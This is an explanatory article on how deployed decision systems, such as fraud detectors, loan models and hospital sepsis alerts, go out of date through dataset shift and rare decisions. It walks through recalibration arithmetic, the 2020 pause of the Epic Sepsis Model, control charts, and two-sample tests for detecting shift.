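# Flagging unreliable outputs in deployed decision systems: stale training data and rarely made decisions

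## How a decision system goes out of date, and what makes a decision rare

A decision system is software that recommends or takes an action in individual cases, using a model fitted to past data. Banks use such systems to stop suspicious card payments and to approve or refuse loans. Hospitals use them to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers have built others that suggest drug doses. These systems work only to the extent that new cases resemble those in the past data.

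When the world changes, a system's training data can become stale and no longer resemble the cases it now faces. Even when the data as a whole still describe the world well, they may contain almost no examples of a particular action the system proposes. Either problem is a reason to raise a flag, a signal that someone should check an output, or the whole system, before relying on it.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, sort the causes of stale data in hospitals into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behavior. For example, a hospital may adopt new diagnosis codes, or an urban hospital may buy rural practices and begin serving different patients. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. The textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates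 Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants start wearing Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, list such feedback loops and changes in the external world among the risks of running machine learning systems.

### Training data and tuning data

Training data are the past cases from which the model learned its predictions or its choice of actions. For a fraud detector, they are old payments, each with a label giving its true outcome (fraud or honest). The trained model gives every new payment a score. Someone then uses tuning data to decide how high the score must be before the bank acts.

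The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, describes tuning data as the cases a manufacturer uses to compare a small number of trained models. It notes that machine-learning researchers often call this "validation", a word the FDA uses for something else. For a system already in use, it is more helpful to define tuning data broadly as the past cases used to choose the thresholds, the calibration and any other settings after training. Calibration means adjusting predicted probabilities until they match observed frequencies. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 of them have it.

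### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the inputs of a case and y for its outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The first form multiplies how common each kind of case is, P(x), by the chance of each outcome for such a case, P(y|x). The second multiplies how common each outcome is, P(y), by the chance of each kind of case given that outcome, P(x|y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the main kinds of shift as a change in one factor while the other stays the same.

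In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that predicts customers' behavior from socio-economic data while its customer base slowly changes. If the customer base gets older, there are more retired customers, but those on a given income behave as they always did. A model that had learned P(y|x) well everywhere would still predict well. Few models have, because they learn P(y|x) best for the kinds of cases that were common in their training data.

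Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Influenza is more common in January than in July, but it produces the same fever and cough in both months. *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that assuming label shift suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the same input implies a different outcome than before. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example in lending. An applicant from before a recession and one from the middle of it carry different risks, even if their incomes and debts are identical.

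These definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) equals P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), so when an outcome becomes more frequent, P(y|x) changes too. For example, a patient with a fever is more likely to have influenza in January. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes this change in its table of what each kind of shift alters. Under concept drift, the table shows that P(x|y) changes as well, so adjusting for the new frequency of outcomes cannot repair the model. The paper calls concept drift the hardest kind of shift, because no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation it was built to learn.

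Concept drift can also be the hardest kind of shift to detect. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap meanings overnight while the stream of pictures stays the same. Because the inputs are the same as they would be if nothing had changed, only new labels can reveal the swap.

Papers use the terms for drift differently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* counts any change in P(x) as covariate drift, whether or not P(y|x) also changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works on monitoring, uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's own predictions, which can be a symptom of label shift but is not the same thing.

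### When the tuning is stale and the model is not

Suppose 100 of 10,000 card payments (1%) are fraudulent, and a detector catches 80% of fraud and wrongly stops 2% of honest payments. It raises 80 correct alerts and 198 wrong ones, so about 29% of its alerts are right. If fraud falls to 0.25%, while the remaining fraudsters use the same methods and honest customers shop as before, the detector still catches 80% of fraud and wrongly stops 2% of honest payments. But with only 25 frauds to find, it raises 20 correct alerts and about 200 wrong ones, so about 9% of its alerts are right.

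In general, if p is the share of fraud, s the share of fraud caught and f the share of honest payments wrongly stopped, the share of alerts that are right is

s p / (s p + f (1 − p)).

The model's s and f have not changed, but the fraud rate, p, has fallen to a quarter of what it was. For that reason alone, an analyst who used to find one fraud in every three or four alerts now finds one in every eleven. The threshold is out of date because it was chosen for the earlier fraud rate.

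The correction also takes only arithmetic, with no retraining. Under label shift, the odds of fraud for any given payment change by the same factor as the overall odds of fraud, here about 0.25. A payment to which the old calibration gave a 50% probability of fraud now has a probability of about 20%. If the bank wants to check payments with a fraud probability of 20% or more, it has to raise the threshold on the old score from 20% to just over 50%. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) derives the general rule that the best recalibration after label shift is the old one followed by a correction for the new frequencies. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) runs its whole comparison on saved probabilities, simulating the shift and then applying the corrections.

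In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested how much changes in class frequency matter in practice on 30 medical image classification tasks. They trained a neural network for each task, then drew test sets in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration generally got worse as class frequencies moved further from those in the balanced development data, and thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over. Their remedy weights each class in the calibration data by its expected frequency in use divided by its frequency in those data, then refits the calibration. Compared with no recalibration, this cut the expected cost of decisions (which equals the error rate when all errors count equally) by 25% on average. It needs an estimate of the new frequencies but no newly labelled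 images. Of 53 published works that used the same data, only one mentioned recalibration.

The experiment tests an easier case than a real hospital would present. Godau and colleagues created the shift by subsampling, which keeps P(x|y) fixed by construction. A clinic with a different disease rate may well also have a different scanner, which could change P(x|y), so they ask for further validation on real data from the new site.

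*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a stale sepsis model, which was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019, with an alert at 10% risk. Among 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false positives than it would have in its own period. A change in the frequency of sepsis can't explain this alone, because it wouldn't change either error rate. Changing the alert threshold can't correct both errors, because it reduces one by increasing the other. Either the later patients with sepsis were harder to distinguish from those without it, or the relation the model had learned no longer held. The two error rates aren't enough to determine which.

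Some systems are already out of date when they are first deployed. Medical data sets usually contain few sick patients, so developers often rebalance them for training. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warn in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that the resulting system tends to over-diagnose the rare condition unless developers later correct for the rebalancing. This is another case of label shift, caused here by the developers' own changes to the data.

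### Rare compared with what?

A rare decision is an action seldom taken in comparable cases, and its support is the number of comparable past cases in which that action was taken. Both definitions require a set of past decisions for counting, which can be either the decisions of people in the training data or the system's own past decisions.

A decision can be rare in the record of doctors' past decisions but routine in the system's own log, or the reverse. Suppose a dosing system has recommended a high dose every day since its installation, although the doctors on record almost never gave one. That recommendation is rare only when compared with the doctors' decisions. If the system had instead always recommended a low dose and one morning switched to a medium dose that doctors often gave, the recommendation would be rare only in the system's log. The switch might have happened because a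 laboratory began reporting results in another unit.

A log of the system's own decisions can also become less useful for spotting unusual ones, because a decision that the system keeps repeating becomes common in the log. Challen and colleagues imagine a heparin pump (heparin prevents blood clots) that keeps learning in use and begins to give dangerously large doses to reach its target faster. The first such dose would stand out against the pump's own history, but by the hundredth, only a comparison with the doctors' record would show that the dose was unusual.

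Rarity also depends on whether one counts across all cases or only among cases of the same kind. Suppose loan officers handled 10,000 applications and asked for a guarantor in 300 of them. The demand is rare overall, at 3%, but if the officers made it for 45 of the 60 applicants who had just started a business, it is the normal decision for that kind of case. A decision that is common overall but rare for one kind of case is more worrying. The officers may have approved 7,000 of the 10,000 applications but only one of the 40 from applicants with a recent bankruptcy. If the system approves another such applicant, that decision has a support of one, which the overall count of approvals would not reveal. The system's prediction about that loan rests on a single outcome, or on applicants who were not much like this one.

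Someone has to choose how much detail to use when describing applicants. That choice determines which applicants count as comparable, and therefore how many decisions count as rare. Most groups are large when applicants are described by two facts, but with fifty facts each applicant is unique and every action has a support of zero.

### Where the two problems meet

A change in the mix of decisions can be a sign of stale data. In the fraud example, the share of payments that trigger an alert is s p + f (1 − p), which is 2.78% when fraud stands at 1% and about 2.2% when it stands at 0.25%. Someone who watched only the alerts could notice the drop and solve the equation for p. *Environment and Distribution Shift* sets out that calculation for any number of outcomes. The calculation relies on the label-shift assumption, though. If fraud had stayed at 1% and the share of honest payments wrongly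 stopped had fallen to 1.4%, alerts would have dropped by about the same amount, but because the system had improved. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly treats changes in decision records, including how often people override the system, as evidence that may indicate a system has left its baseline but doesn't establish why.

Shift also creates cases that have few similar examples in the training data. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* notes that a measurement doctors seldom ordered when the training data were collected may become routine. The model then regularly receives inputs that were rare in its training data. Reweighting that data helps only if it contains some of these cases.

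But either problem can occur without the other. A system trained last week on excellent data can recommend an action with a support of one, since some situations are uncommon in any year. A decision with thousands of precedents can also be wrong because its data is stale. Challen and colleagues give the example of a drug withdrawn over safety concerns. The system has a long record of that drug and no historical data on the alternative, so counting precedents would favor the drug that doctors must no longer give.

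### The vocabulary of flags

A fraud detector's alert is a decision about a payment, whereas a flag is a warning about the detector. A flag can attach to one output, for example because nobody has approved a similar loan, or to the whole system, perhaps because the payments since Monday do not resemble the training data. One case is enough to flag an output, and the natural response is deferral, which hands the case to a person, or a fallback, which is a simpler trusted procedure. Flagging the system takes many cases, and the people in charge may respond by recalibrating, retraining or switching it off. Neither flag implies the other. A system can be out of date, for instance, while most of its outputs are still sound.

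A false alarm is a flag raised when nothing relevant has changed, or when the flagged output is sound. A statistically significant change may still be irrelevant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) recounts a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a change in the inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations.

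Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a harmful change and the first flag. In the fraud example, the fall in alerts from 2.78% to 2.2% reaches three standard errors (a measure of chance variation) only after about 7,100 payments. If a bank set the threshold at two standard errors, it would need about 3,200 payments, but chance alone would raise a flag in about one check in 44 instead of one in 740.

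Label delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its true outcome. A cardholder may take weeks to dispute a payment, and a borrower may take years to default. Any check that compares predictions with outcomes therefore has a detection delay at least as long as the label delay. Label-free monitoring, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs, avoids this wait but cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

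## A hospital sepsis alert switched off in April 2020

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts from its sepsis model. Nurses had reported too many alerts.

The hospital was using the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems includes in its electronic health record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version as a penalized logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Epic fitted it to 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, explains the score in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset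 of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Michigan set its alert threshold at 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

Within a few weeks, the mix of hospital patients had changed. Hospitals cancelled elective surgery to make room for the expected surge, so many of their healthier patients were gone. The COVID-19 patients who arrived often had a fever, which is also a sign of bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter by Singh, Finlayson and colleagues, reports that the pandemic altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, because if a virus causes most of the new fevers, the same temperature implies a lower chance of bacterial sepsis. The letter also lists a change in the patients' demographics as a cause of the alert's problems, which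 on its own would be covariate shift.

Singh recalls that the nurses found the number of alerts "untenable". His committee then decided to stop them. The letter calls this decommissioning the model, but "pause" is more accurate, since the hospital later turned the alerts back on.

### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses' impression matched the number of alerts, and whether other hospitals saw the same thing. They collected the model's scores at 24 hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 and aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. To make the hospitals comparable, they applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The totals for all 24 hospitals were as follows.

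| Days from first case to start of week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Total alerts rose by 43% between the week starting 21 days before the first case and the week starting 21 days after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later, alerts were 58% above their earlier level. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

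These numbers support the nurses' complaint about volume, but they don't show that the model had become less accurate, which Wong and colleagues did not measure. They caution that cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, and nothing else had changed, the remaining 6,634 patients would still have had 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The actual figure was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients with higher scores, who may really have been in more danger. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care.

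Even a correct alert might not have helped much. According to the study, hospitals had designed many of their responses to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and these responses may not suit a patient with a virus. The nurses also had less time to respond. A hospital could therefore have good reason to pause the alerts without knowing whether the model's accuracy had changed.

There are still reasons to suspect that it had. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, several health conditions or cancer. A hospital that suddenly has sicker patients might see a similar decline. The model also relied partly on what doctors were already doing, since its inputs included antibiotics. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)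 reports that the model was no better than a coin toss when it was tested using only data from before patients received tests or treatment. If doctors gave antibiotics to more patients with fevers in March 2020, this could have raised the scores too. The alert counts can't separate that effect from the others.

### Charting the alert rate

A nurse who complains about too many alerts is comparing today with an ordinary day. A control chart shows the same comparison in numbers by plotting a statistic over time, such as the daily share of patients with an alert, with limits that mark its normal range.

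In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend that hospitals monitor their models with these charts, which come from manufacturing. The charts help distinguish common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change such as a new disease or treatment guideline. A point outside the limits suggests a special cause, which people then have to identify. Charting alerts or inputs is a form of label-free monitoring.

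Suppose a hospital has 500 patients a day and its model normally alerts on 9% of them, or 45 patients. If the patients are independent of each other, the standard deviation (sigma) of the daily share is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 500) ≈ 0.0128,

or about 1.28 percentage points. The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, usually has limits three sigma above and below the average. Here the upper limit is 9% + 3 × 1.28%, or about 12.8%, so the hospital would raise a flag on any day when 65 or more patients had alerts. Chance alone would cause this less than once a year. The lower limit, about 5.2%, is useful as well, because a sudden fall in alerts could mean that the model has stopped receiving laboratory results.

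If the alert rate at this invented hospital had followed the average of the 24 real ones, the chart would probably not have flagged anything in the second week after the first COVID-19 case. With an alert rate of 11% that week, each day had only about a one in 20 chance of crossing the limit. With the third week's rate of 15%, a flag was almost certain within two days. It would have come roughly one to two weeks before Michigan's pause, though the nurses may well have complained before the pause too.

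In the second week, the share of patients with alerts had started to rise, but the total number of alerts was slightly below normal because the hospitals were emptying. A chart of the total would therefore have shown the change in patients later than a chart of the share. But the total is a better measure of the work that alerts create for nurses, so a hospital has reason to plot both.

### Adding up small changes

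The Shewhart chart treats each day separately, which makes it slow to detect small changes that last. Suppose the average number of patients with alerts at the invented hospital rises from 45 to 51 a day and stays there. About one day in 40 would reach the 65 patients needed for a flag, so the first flag would take about 40 days on average.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from successive days instead. To look for a rise, the hospital would do the following:

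1. Choose the size of change it wants to catch, here six extra patients a day, and add half of it to the normal number. This gives a reference value of 45 + 3 = 48.
2. Each day, subtract 48 from the number of patients with alerts and add the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero. Otherwise a long quiet period could build up a large negative total that would hide a later rise.
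4. Raise a flag when the total exceeds a limit, here 32, which is five times the standard deviation of the daily count (6.4 patients).

If x is the number of patients with alerts on day t, the running total S is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − 48).

Here is how that could go in the first nine days after the rise:

| Day | Patients with alerts | Difference from 48 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
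| 1 | 46 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | +4 | 4 |
| 3 | 57 | +9 | 13 |
| 4 | 49 | +1 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 | −4 | 10 |
| 6 | 58 | +10 | 20 |
| 7 | 53 | +5 | 25 |
| 8 | 50 | +2 | 27 |
| 9 | 55 | +7 | 34 |

The total passes 32 on the ninth day, although no single day came close to 65 alerts. This CUSUM chart would take about 11 days on average to detect the change, with a false alarm rate similar to the Shewhart chart's.

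CUSUM is faster because it adds up results across days, and a lasting change then grows more quickly than chance variation. Six extra patients are hard to notice in a single day, since chance commonly moves the count by about six in either direction. After nine days the extra patients add up to 54, while the standard deviation of the nine-day count is only about 19. CUSUM would have no advantage for a sudden jump to 21% of patients, because both charts would flag it on the first day.

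Feng and colleagues note that CUSUM assumes a known mean and variance before the change, and that its user has to specify the size of shift to look for. The normal mean and variance are hard to establish in real hospitals. In the study of 24 hospitals, the weekly share of patients with alerts ranged from about 8.5% to 9.6% even before the pandemic reached them. That is nearly four times the scatter expected if every patient on every day were independent. They aren't, because someone who triggers an alert on Monday may still be in the hospital on Tuesday, and infections vary with the season.

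A hospital should therefore set its limits using its own past weeks as well as the formula. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the expected value from known influences such as the season, then charting the difference between the observed and expected values. Without such a correction, a CUSUM chart can add up a harmless winter rise until it raises a flag, and repeated false alarms may lead the people who run the monitor to ignore it.

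Neither chart would have shown why Michigan's alerts had increased. Tests on the input data can help locate a change. Feng and colleagues also recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, which groups possible reasons for a drop in performance so that staff can investigate them one by one.

### A checklist for the people using the model

The 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues includes a checklist of 14 questions about its three groups of causes. The technology questions cover new measuring devices, software and ways of recording data. The questions on population and setting cover new patient groups, new kinds of clinic, new treatments, changes in how common a disease is, the seasons, and unexpected events such as a new disease. The behavior questions cover incentives for clinicians, patients' habits, clinical practice, the definitions of diseases, and the AI system's effects on its users.

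For most questions, the checklist gives separate advice to the hospital's governance committee and to frontline clinicians. After a software update, for example, the committee should look for statistical changes in a model's inputs and outputs, while clinicians should report if the model seems to behave differently for some patients. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe how a model for predicting deaths in intensive care suddenly deteriorated when a hospital changed its data management software. The new software recorded the same measurements differently, and the model worked again once researchers adapted its inputs.

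Clinicians can also know about changes that are hard to see in the data. One of the supplement's examples is troponin, a blood test for heart damage. Older versions were positive almost exclusively in patients having a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive ones can be positive for many other reasons. A doctor who uses the new test learns this quickly, but a model that receives only "positive" cannot tell which version was used. For sepsis, the labels can change too. After Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately.

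Under the checklist, committees should handle an unexpected event like the pandemic by monitoring performance and keeping channels open for reports from clinicians. Depending on the cause, the remedy may be retraining or temporary deactivation. More generally, clinicians should watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgment. The committee should make these predictions easy to report, and it should tell anyone who reports a problem what happened next.

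This is sensible advice, and Michigan's pause shows that it can lead to action. But the letter uses the case as an illustration and doesn't measure how often frontline reports are right or how many problems they miss. Reports like those from Michigan's nurses can also reflect the nurses' lack of time as much as the alert's lack of accuracy, so a hospital that receives them needs to check both.

Frontline reports are probably much better at detecting unnecessary alerts than missing ones. A nurse notices an unnecessary alert immediately, but when the model misses a patient, there is no alert to report. The Epic model was already missing many patients with sepsis before the pandemic. The validation by Wong and colleagues covered 38,455 Michigan hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of these cases while alerting on 18% of all hospitalizations, according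 to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

The same study used the AUC to measure how well the model ranked patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from Michigan Medicine, reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had claimed. The Michigan researchers attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and differed from theirs. This weakness predates the pandemic, so the pandemic can't have caused it.

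### What became of the model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. All four had used the first version for live alerts until they switched, so Michigan must have resumed its alerts after April 2020. Michigan began testing the new version in November 2024.

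The new version did better than the old one at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the share of patients with alerts who had sepsis ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26%. The thresholds themselves ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or get many more alerts than it expected, even with a model tuned to its own patients.

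These figures count each hospital stay once, which can make the alerts look more useful than they are to the staff who receive them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used the highest relevant score for each stay, but 0.62 when they assessed predictions repeatedly throughout the stay. The second method found about 24 false alerts for every correct one. The researchers expect local tuning would improve these results.

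*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined evaluations published up to August 2025 and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replies that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. That is a fair reason not to judge the second version by this average, but Epic's figures for August 2025 show that more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second.

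The second version has also been tested for drift. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained it on patients from the first five months of 2023 at Mass General Brigham, one of the health systems in the 2020 alert study. They then ran it silently from March to August 2024, so that the scores couldn't influence treatment, calculated its accuracy every week, and detected no drift. The model kept its accuracy on patients a year newer than its training data, but the test period had no disruption comparable to the spring of 2020.

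## Seven Toronto hospitals: testing whether new patients differ from the training data

A control chart of alerts tracks a single number, which can stay steady even when the inputs behind it change. This could happen if a hospital starts admitting more young, healthy patients and more very ill ones at the same time. A two-sample test checks for such changes directly by testing whether two sets of cases, here the patients in the training data and those admitted since, come from the same distribution.

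Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried this on the records of 143,049 patients from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals, covering January 2010 to August 2020. Their model uses 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative details, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. It makes its first prediction 24 hours after admission and updates it daily. The researchers trained the model on patients from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on patients from 2019 and 2020.

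In 2022 the researchers ran a retrospective test, using the model on old admissions as though it had been running at the time. No doctor saw its predictions, and no hospital had to decide what to do about a flag.

The monitoring is label-free and works as follows:

1. Choose a set of old cases and a set of new ones, such as patients from two kinds of hospital or from two periods.
2. Run both sets through a model trained on the old cases, and keep only its outputs.
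3. Compare the two sets of outputs with a two-sample test. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a shift, which means that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in 20.
4. Repeat the test with more and more new patients, to find out how many it needs.
5. To follow changes over time, test the patients from a 14-day window, then move the window forward by a day and test again.

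The researchers chose the test in step 3, maximum mean discrepancy, by trying several tests on artificial shifts made by adding random noise to the records or swapping features.

### Comparing one input at a time

The simplest tests compare a single input. Suppose the patients on an invented ward have the following ages.

| Age | Old patients | New patients | Gap between running totals | Contribution to PSI |
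|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 0.069 |
| 45–64 | 20% | 25% | 15 points | 0.011 |
| 65–79 | 30% | 30% | 15 points | 0 |
| 80 and over | 40% | 25% | 0 points | 0.071 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the running totals. If F(z) is the share of patients whose age is z or less, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two sets at any age:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

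Here 30% of the old patients are under 65, compared with 45% of the new ones, so D is 0.15. With n patients in each set, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) by chance one time in 20. That limit is 0.19 for 100 patients per set, so a gap of 0.15 could easily be chance. For 500 patients per set the limit is 0.086, so the same gap is clear evidence of a change.

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) instead, usually to compare the credit scores of new applicants with those of earlier ones. It divides the cases into bands and adds up a term for each band. If p is a band's share of the old cases and q its share of the new ones, then

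PSI = sum over bands of (q − p) × ln(q / p).

Both factors have the same sign, so a band adds to the total whether its share rises or falls. The four bands in the table give a PSI of 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so a PSI of 0.15 would be worth a closer look.

That rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten bands, a very large set of old cases and only 100 new ones, chance produces an average PSI of about 0.09 when nothing has changed. A small lender that checks its applicants every month would therefore regularly cross the 0.1 line by chance. With 100,000 applicants, the rule misses many changes that would be highly significant on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which can be an advantage because many of them are too small to matter. PSI also depends on where the bands start and end, and the formula is undefined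 if a band is empty in either set.

### Comparing many inputs at once

Testing each of the Toronto model's 91 inputs separately at the 5% level would flag four or five of them by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so an input would be flagged only if its p-value were below about 0.00055. This makes each test much stricter, and the tests can still miss a change in how the inputs combine if each input looks the same on its own.

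In an extreme, invented example, half of the old patients have both a fever and a high white-cell count, and the other half have neither. Among the new patients, half have only a fever and half have only a high white-cell count. Each sign is as common as before, so testing each one separately would find no difference, even though no new patient has the same combination of signs as any old patient.

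Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole patients. It needs a measure of similarity between two patients, a common choice being

k = exp(−d² / σ),

where d is the distance between their inputs and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The statistic is then

MMD² = (average k between two old patients) + (average k between two new patients) − 2 × (average k between an old and a new patient).

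If both sets come from the same distribution, patients are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel to about zero. In the example, each sign is coded as 0 or 1 and σ is 1. Two patients from the same set either match on both signs, with a similarity of 1, or differ on both, with a similarity of 0.135, so their average similarity is 0.568. An old and a new patient differ on exactly one sign, with a similarity of 0.368. The result is 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40.

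To test whether chance could explain such a value, the analyst pools all the patients, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates MMD². The analyst repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD² at least as large as the original.

Another approach is to train a second model, a classifier, to tell old cases from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of the old cases and half of the new ones, then tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guess, so its accuracy should be near 50% when the test contains equal numbers of old and new cases. With n test cases, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of √(0.25 / n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases. An accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance about one time in 20. The classifier also ranks the new cases by how easily it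 can tell them from the old ones, so staff can look at the most unusual first.

### Testing the model's outputs

The Toronto researchers had up to six days of values for each of 91 inputs, or 546 numbers per patient. With so many numbers, most of the differences between patients are unrelated to any shift, and they can hide the differences that are related. Step 2 of the pipeline avoids this problem by reducing each patient to the model's outputs.

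The main earlier evidence for this choice comes from tests on images. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to recognize handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the test set, for example by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing many examples of one digit, and counted how often each method detected the change.

| New images | Each pixel tested separately | Each model output tested separately | Classifier for old and new images |
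|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% | 67% |

Using the outputs worked best at every sample size, but missed a fifth of the shifts even with 10,000 images. The classifier did badly with few images because it had too little to learn from.

There was already a theoretical reason to expect this for label shift. When the frequency of outcomes changes, the mix of predictions changes too, as in the earlier card-payment example, provided the model distinguishes the outcomes well enough. Rabanser and colleagues found that testing the outputs also worked for many shifts that break the label-shift assumption.

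However, they found that with 1,000 images, MMD on the outputs detected 50% of shifts, while separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction detected 70%. In Toronto, MMD on the outputs performed best. The best test evidently depends on the data, so a hospital has reason to choose one as the Toronto team did, by trying several on artificial shifts in its own records.

Testing only the outputs can miss a change in the mix of patients, because very different patients can have the same predicted risk. If a ward replaced some of its frail older patients with younger ones who were equally likely to die, the test might not detect the change. Some failures also happen without any change in the inputs, and no test in this section can detect those.

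### What had changed in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues detected shifts between age groups, and among patients under 65 the shifts were larger for younger patients. They found no significant shift between men and women. Patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care institutions also differed from the rest.

Models trained at the five academic hospitals transferred to the two community hospitals, but not the other way around. The researchers suggest this may be because community hospitals admit more patients from nursing homes and because the two types serve different areas, suburban and urban. When they moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, the AUC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) fell by 0.26. The AUPRC reflects how many of a model's alerts are right, so the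 model ranked younger patients better overall, but its highest scores became less useful.

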